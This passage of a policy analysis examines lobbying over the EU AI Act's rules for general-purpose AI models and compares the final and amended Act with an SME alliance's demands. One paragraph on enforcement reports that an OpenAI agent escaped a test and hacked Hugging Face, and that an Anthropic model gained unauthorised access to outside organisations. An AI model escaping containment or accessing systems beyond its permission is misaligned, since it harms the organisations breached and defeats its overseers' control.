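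### Who influenced the talks?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted the lobbying meetings on AI that officials and politicians disclosed in 2023. By mid-October, members of the European Parliament had registered 277, of which 185 were with companies or trade associations. Senior Commission officials had disclosed 97, of which 84 (87 per cent) were with industry. In a later article, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put industry's share of the Commission's meetings in 2023 at 78 per cent.

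These figures show that business had far more access than civil society, but they are of little use for understanding the dispute over self-regulation. Of the 277 meetings in Parliament, 225 took place before its vote in June, and the figures do not separate companies that wanted rules for foundation models from those that opposed them. The alliance's own meetings would presumably count as meetings with a trade association.

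Corporate Europe Observatory claims more specifically that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" after Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had lobbied for months. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, Olaf Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended a cabinet retreat in August. In papers that the campaign group LobbyControl obtained, the company argued for regulating applications rather than models, a position the German government later took.

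Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs. While in office in 2022, O had called for more regulation. France's transparency authority later barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues. Mistral and another start-up, Dust, attended a dinner with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next.

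This is strong evidence of access, but the governments also had their own motives. In April 2023, an internal German economy ministry memo recommended making the ministry more visible in AI because of the media coverage. Both governments wanted national AI companies that could compete with American ones, and might have opposed binding rules without much persuasion.

*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, reaches a conclusion similar to Corporate Europe Observatory's. Wang used drafts, position papers, lobbying records and news reports to trace the negotiations from June 2022 to December 2023. EU lawmakers largely resisted the multinationals until mid-2023 but made major concessions after Mistral and Aleph Alpha became involved. Wang attributes this to the European companies' access to their governments,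 the credibility of their technical information, and values they shared with policymakers, such as technological sovereignty. The sequence fits this explanation, but the governments could also have acted mainly for reasons of industrial policy.

Wang calls these companies small and medium-sized enterprises, but they developed foundation models, while the alliance spoke mainly for small firms that used them. Politicians who wanted to help "European SMEs" could therefore cite small companies on either side.

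In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had already been planning the deal during the negotiations, and reported that participants had noticed less lobbying from the American companies towards the end. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The timing makes the question fair, but it does not prove that Mistral and Microsoft coordinated their lobbying.

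Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that Aleph Alpha had later moved away from developing the most advanced models and towards AI services for businesses, including adapting other companies' models.

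## How did the final rules compare with what the alliance asked for?

The final trilogue reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after 37 hours of talks. All providers of GPAI models would have binding duties, and providers of the most powerful models would have more. In *The European AI Act is here!*, Thierry Breton (2023), the commissioner responsible, said developers would also have to share important information with downstream providers, "including many SMEs". He blamed the resistance on companies "backed by non-EU countries" and did not mention that France, Germany and Italy had proposed self-regulation three weeks earlier.

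The European DIGITAL SME Alliance was pleased with the deal and wrote in its statement that it reflected "many of the requests" the alliance had made. The statement did not mention third-party conformity assessment of the largest models, which the alliance had demanded days earlier but did not get. The alliance's president, Oliver Grün, warned that the many new rules the EU was introducing could hold back innovation unless practical guidance came quickly.

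The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In July 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed some duties and eased others for small firms. The table compares the alliance's demands with the amended Act.

| The alliance's demand | What the Act provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for the largest models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Met |
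| Third-party conformity assessment of those models | No outside check before sale; the AI Office can evaluate a model | Not met |
| Deregulation for small model makers | Basic duties for every GPAI provider (Article 53), with an exception for open-source models and some allowance for size | Partly met |
| Thresholds for computing power, business users and end users | Automatic presumption only for computing power (Article 51); user numbers are criteria for the Commission (Annex XIII) | Partly met |
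| A precise definition of "high-risk" | Exceptions for minor uses (Article 6(3)) and, since 2026, a narrower "safety component" | Largely met |
| A fair division of duties along the supply chain (2022) | Information for downstream providers (Annex XII); written agreements with suppliers (Article 25) from December 2027 | Largely met |

### The largest models

Under Article 51, a GPAI model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception.

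The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's size, benchmark results and number of registered end users. The annex presumes a large effect on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. In the presidency's draft of 28 November 2023, the same figure was enough to trigger the presumption. In the final Act it is only one factor in the Commission's decision, so the test that suited the alliance best no longer has an automatic effect.

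A model that is cheap to train can fall below the threshold. Its provider then has none of the heavier duties, no matter how many European firms build on the model, unless the Commission designates it. The SME guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site run by the Future of Life Institute, lists the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 among those that probably fall below the threshold.

In December 2023 the alliance estimated that the threshold "likely includes only three US-based companies right now". That was plausible at the time, but by February 2025 the research group Epoch had counted 15 models above the threshold, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. They included models from OpenAI and Google, but also Mistral Large 2 from France, Aramco's Metabrain from Saudi Arabia and ByteDance's Doubao Pro from China. The number is almost certainly higher now, because developers have kept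 using more computing power and the Omnibus did not change the threshold.

Mistral AI therefore appears to be covered by the rules for models with systemic risk. Epoch's figure is an outside estimate, not a legal finding, but Mistral also signed the part of the code of practice meant for providers of such models. Mistral Large 2 came out in 2024, and the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The alliance had described the criteria as ones "that exclude SMEs". In practice the cost of training keeps most small firms out of this category, but Article 51 has no exemption for them.

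Providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model against theft and tampering. These are the strict rules the alliance wanted, but they do little for its members directly. Signatories of the code of practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. A small firm that sells hiring software is more worried about bias. A downstream firm's own compliance depends on how the finished product is used, and artificialintelligenceact.eu points out that it "does not matter" whether the underlying model has systemic risk.

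### Who checks the models?

No independent body has to approve a GPAI model before its provider sells it. The provider carries out the tests that Article 55 requires and keeps the records.

The code of practice adds an outside check for providers that sign it, but this check is weaker than the conformity assessment the alliance had in mind. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The two main exceptions are when a model is similar to one the provider has already shown to be safe enough, and when the provider has searched for suitable evaluators and could not find any. The provider also chooses the evaluator, and a poor result does not automatically stop the release.

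The AI Office can evaluate a model, with outside experts if it wants, when a provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating systemic risks. It can demand access to the model to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so the office has to choose which cases to take on.

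The Omnibus comes slightly closer to the alliance's demand in one area. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own GPAI model, and that kind of system needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is now generally responsible for the assessment and must have an independent body carry it out. The rule covers only finished systems, and few high-risk uses need a third-party assessment.

### Relief for small model makers

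The Act did not go as far as the deregulation the alliance had wanted for small model makers. Article 53 gives every GPAI provider, whatever its size, four duties:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, including the results of the model's evaluation
- give information to downstream providers
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

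These duties do not apply to very small models. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would generally treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk. A model with 7 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens (fragments of words).

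Providers of open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation or inform downstream firms, unless the model has systemic risk. The exception helps small developers that publish their models, but it takes documentation away from the small firms that use them. The alliance's two aims had already conflicted in this way in the 2022 French draft.

The Act also requires the commitments in a code of practice to reflect differences in size and capacity between providers (Article 56). But small model makers get less protection from large fines than other small firms do. For most breaches of the Act, the maximum fine for an SME is a fixed sum or a share of its turnover, whichever is lower. Article 101, which covers fines for GPAI providers, has no such rule. A company with a turnover of €10 million that breached its duties as the provider of a high-risk system would face a fine of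 at most €300,000, or 3 per cent of its turnover. If it breached its duties as a GPAI provider, the maximum would be €15 million. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to impose one close to that figure.

### The high-risk category

Article 6(3) contains the filter that negotiators had agreed on in principle in October 2023. A system on the high-risk list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or prepares for an assessment that a person will make. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system. The Omnibus shortened the registration form.

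The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that only optimises performance or provides convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This makes it easier to classify predictive maintenance software, which appliedAI could not classify. A program that only helps a factory schedule repairs is now outside the category, though it may still count if its failure could injure a worker.

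The alliance's statement on the deal called the new definition of high-risk AI "precise" and "limited". "Limited" is fair, but "precise" is more doubtful because the exemption still depends on what counts as a significant risk.

### The CV-screening firm under the final Act

The 20-person firm from the earlier example cannot use these exceptions. A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list, and ranking applicants by their CVs is profiling. The European Commission's overview of the Act gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

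The firm is better informed than it would have been under the 2021 draft. Its supplier must give it the information listed in Annex XII, which includes:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the uses the supplier forbids
- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the technical means needed to build the model into a product
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the supplier selected and prepared them

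The non-paper's examples had left out the origin of the training data. The final rules still give the firm no automatic right to the supplier's bias-detection methods or test results, which belong to the documentation for the AI Office. The supplier must keep its documents up to date but does not have to warn the firm before changing the model. However, Article 53 requires the supplier to provide enough information for the firm to understand the model's limits and meet its own obligations, and the firm could use this requirement to ask for more. Suppliers that have signed the code of practice have promised to answer such requests within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional.

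The firm must still do most of the compliance work, from risk management to quality management, and it carries out the conformity assessment itself. Article 10 is milder than in the 2021 draft and now requires training data to be complete and error-free only "to the best extent possible". The Omnibus added further relief by letting SMEs of any size use a simplified quality management system, previously reserved for firms with fewer than ten staff. This lowers the cost of quality management, the item behind the best-known cost estimates. Firms with partner or linked enterprises are excluded, so a start-up could lose this relief if a larger company buys a stake of 25 per cent or more.

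Article 25 matters more for the balance of power between the two companies. It requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the firm needs to comply fully. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies that need such an agreement, and made breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of open-source GPAI models are included, which could close the gap that Article 53 leaves. However, the firm could also be fined if there is no proper agreement, and a large supplier will probably write the terms. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, which the alliance listed among the benefits of the deal, but a supplier can refuse to use them.

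The firm might also want to train the model further on its own CVs. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would become a GPAI provider only if this took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Computing power grows roughly in line with the amount of text, so if the supplier trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the firm would need about 5 trillion. If the firm has 200,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, it has 200 million tokens, about 1/25,000 of that amount. Almost no small firm will exceed this threshold by accident, and one that did would have GPAI duties only for its own changes.

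### What survived of the non-paper

The three governments lost on their main point, since the duties are binding. But Article 53 requires documentation that resembles their model card, and their code of conduct became the code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The non-paper would have replaced statutory duties with the code, whereas the Act imposes duties and lets providers use the code to show that they meet them. A provider that does not sign has the same duties and must show compliance in some other way. Under the Omnibus, the EU regulation amending the Act, the Commission can no longer make a code generally valid across the EU by a formal act. The regulation's recitals also state that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so a signatory can still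 be found in breach.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, despite their lobbying in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The governments had also wanted a period without penalties. They got something similar, because GPAI providers' duties began on 2 August 2025 but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

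### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine.

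The AI Office soon used these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported that more than 30 companies received requests, which covered safety, security and copyright. That number covers GPAI providers in general, so it does not show how many are above the threshold for systemic risk. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) noted that the requests went to companies that develop or sell models, not to small firms that build on them. The alliance had argued for this division of responsibility.

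In the best-known cases, from the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The AI Office found the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information on subjects including external evaluation, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties apply to models on the EU market, and OpenAI's agent was still in testing.

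These are early steps, and none of the reports describes a fine or a restriction on a model. A new complaint channel may matter more to the alliance's members. A downstream provider can use it to report a supplier whose documentation falls short, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### The alliance since 2024

After the Act was settled, the alliance turned to its own members' duties. It signed a joint letter in which European technology companies complained that rushed talks on the detailed rules favoured large firms, according to the summary on the alliance's policy page.

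In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, the alliance's secretary general, Sebastiano Toffaletti (2025), asked the EU in October 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties for SMEs until at least six months after the relevant standards, sandboxes and guidance were ready. Only 15 of the 45 planned standards had come out, and as of May only Spain had a sandbox ready. Toffaletti argued that large foundation model providers could absorb the cost of this uncertainty but small firms could not. His request was consistent with the alliance's 2023 position because it did not ask to delay the duties of GPAI providers.

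The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The alliance welcomed the proposal's delay and called the changes "small but meaningful steps". But in its paper *Digital Omnibus*, it also argued that simpler rules would not end Europe's dependence on foreign technology, since the EU imports more than 80 per cent of its digital services. It wanted public buyers to prefer European products, and an industrial policy to help European firms work together.

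The adopted Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, for companies of every size. The new date applies whether or not the standards are ready. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes, so a firm in a country that waits until the deadline would have four months to use one before the duties start, instead of the six the alliance had asked for.

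The delay also has a drawback for small firms. Article 25 is in the same part of the Act, so the duty to sign a written agreement with the model's supplier will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027 either. Until then, the CV-screening firm has to rely on Article 53 and the terms of its supplier's contract.
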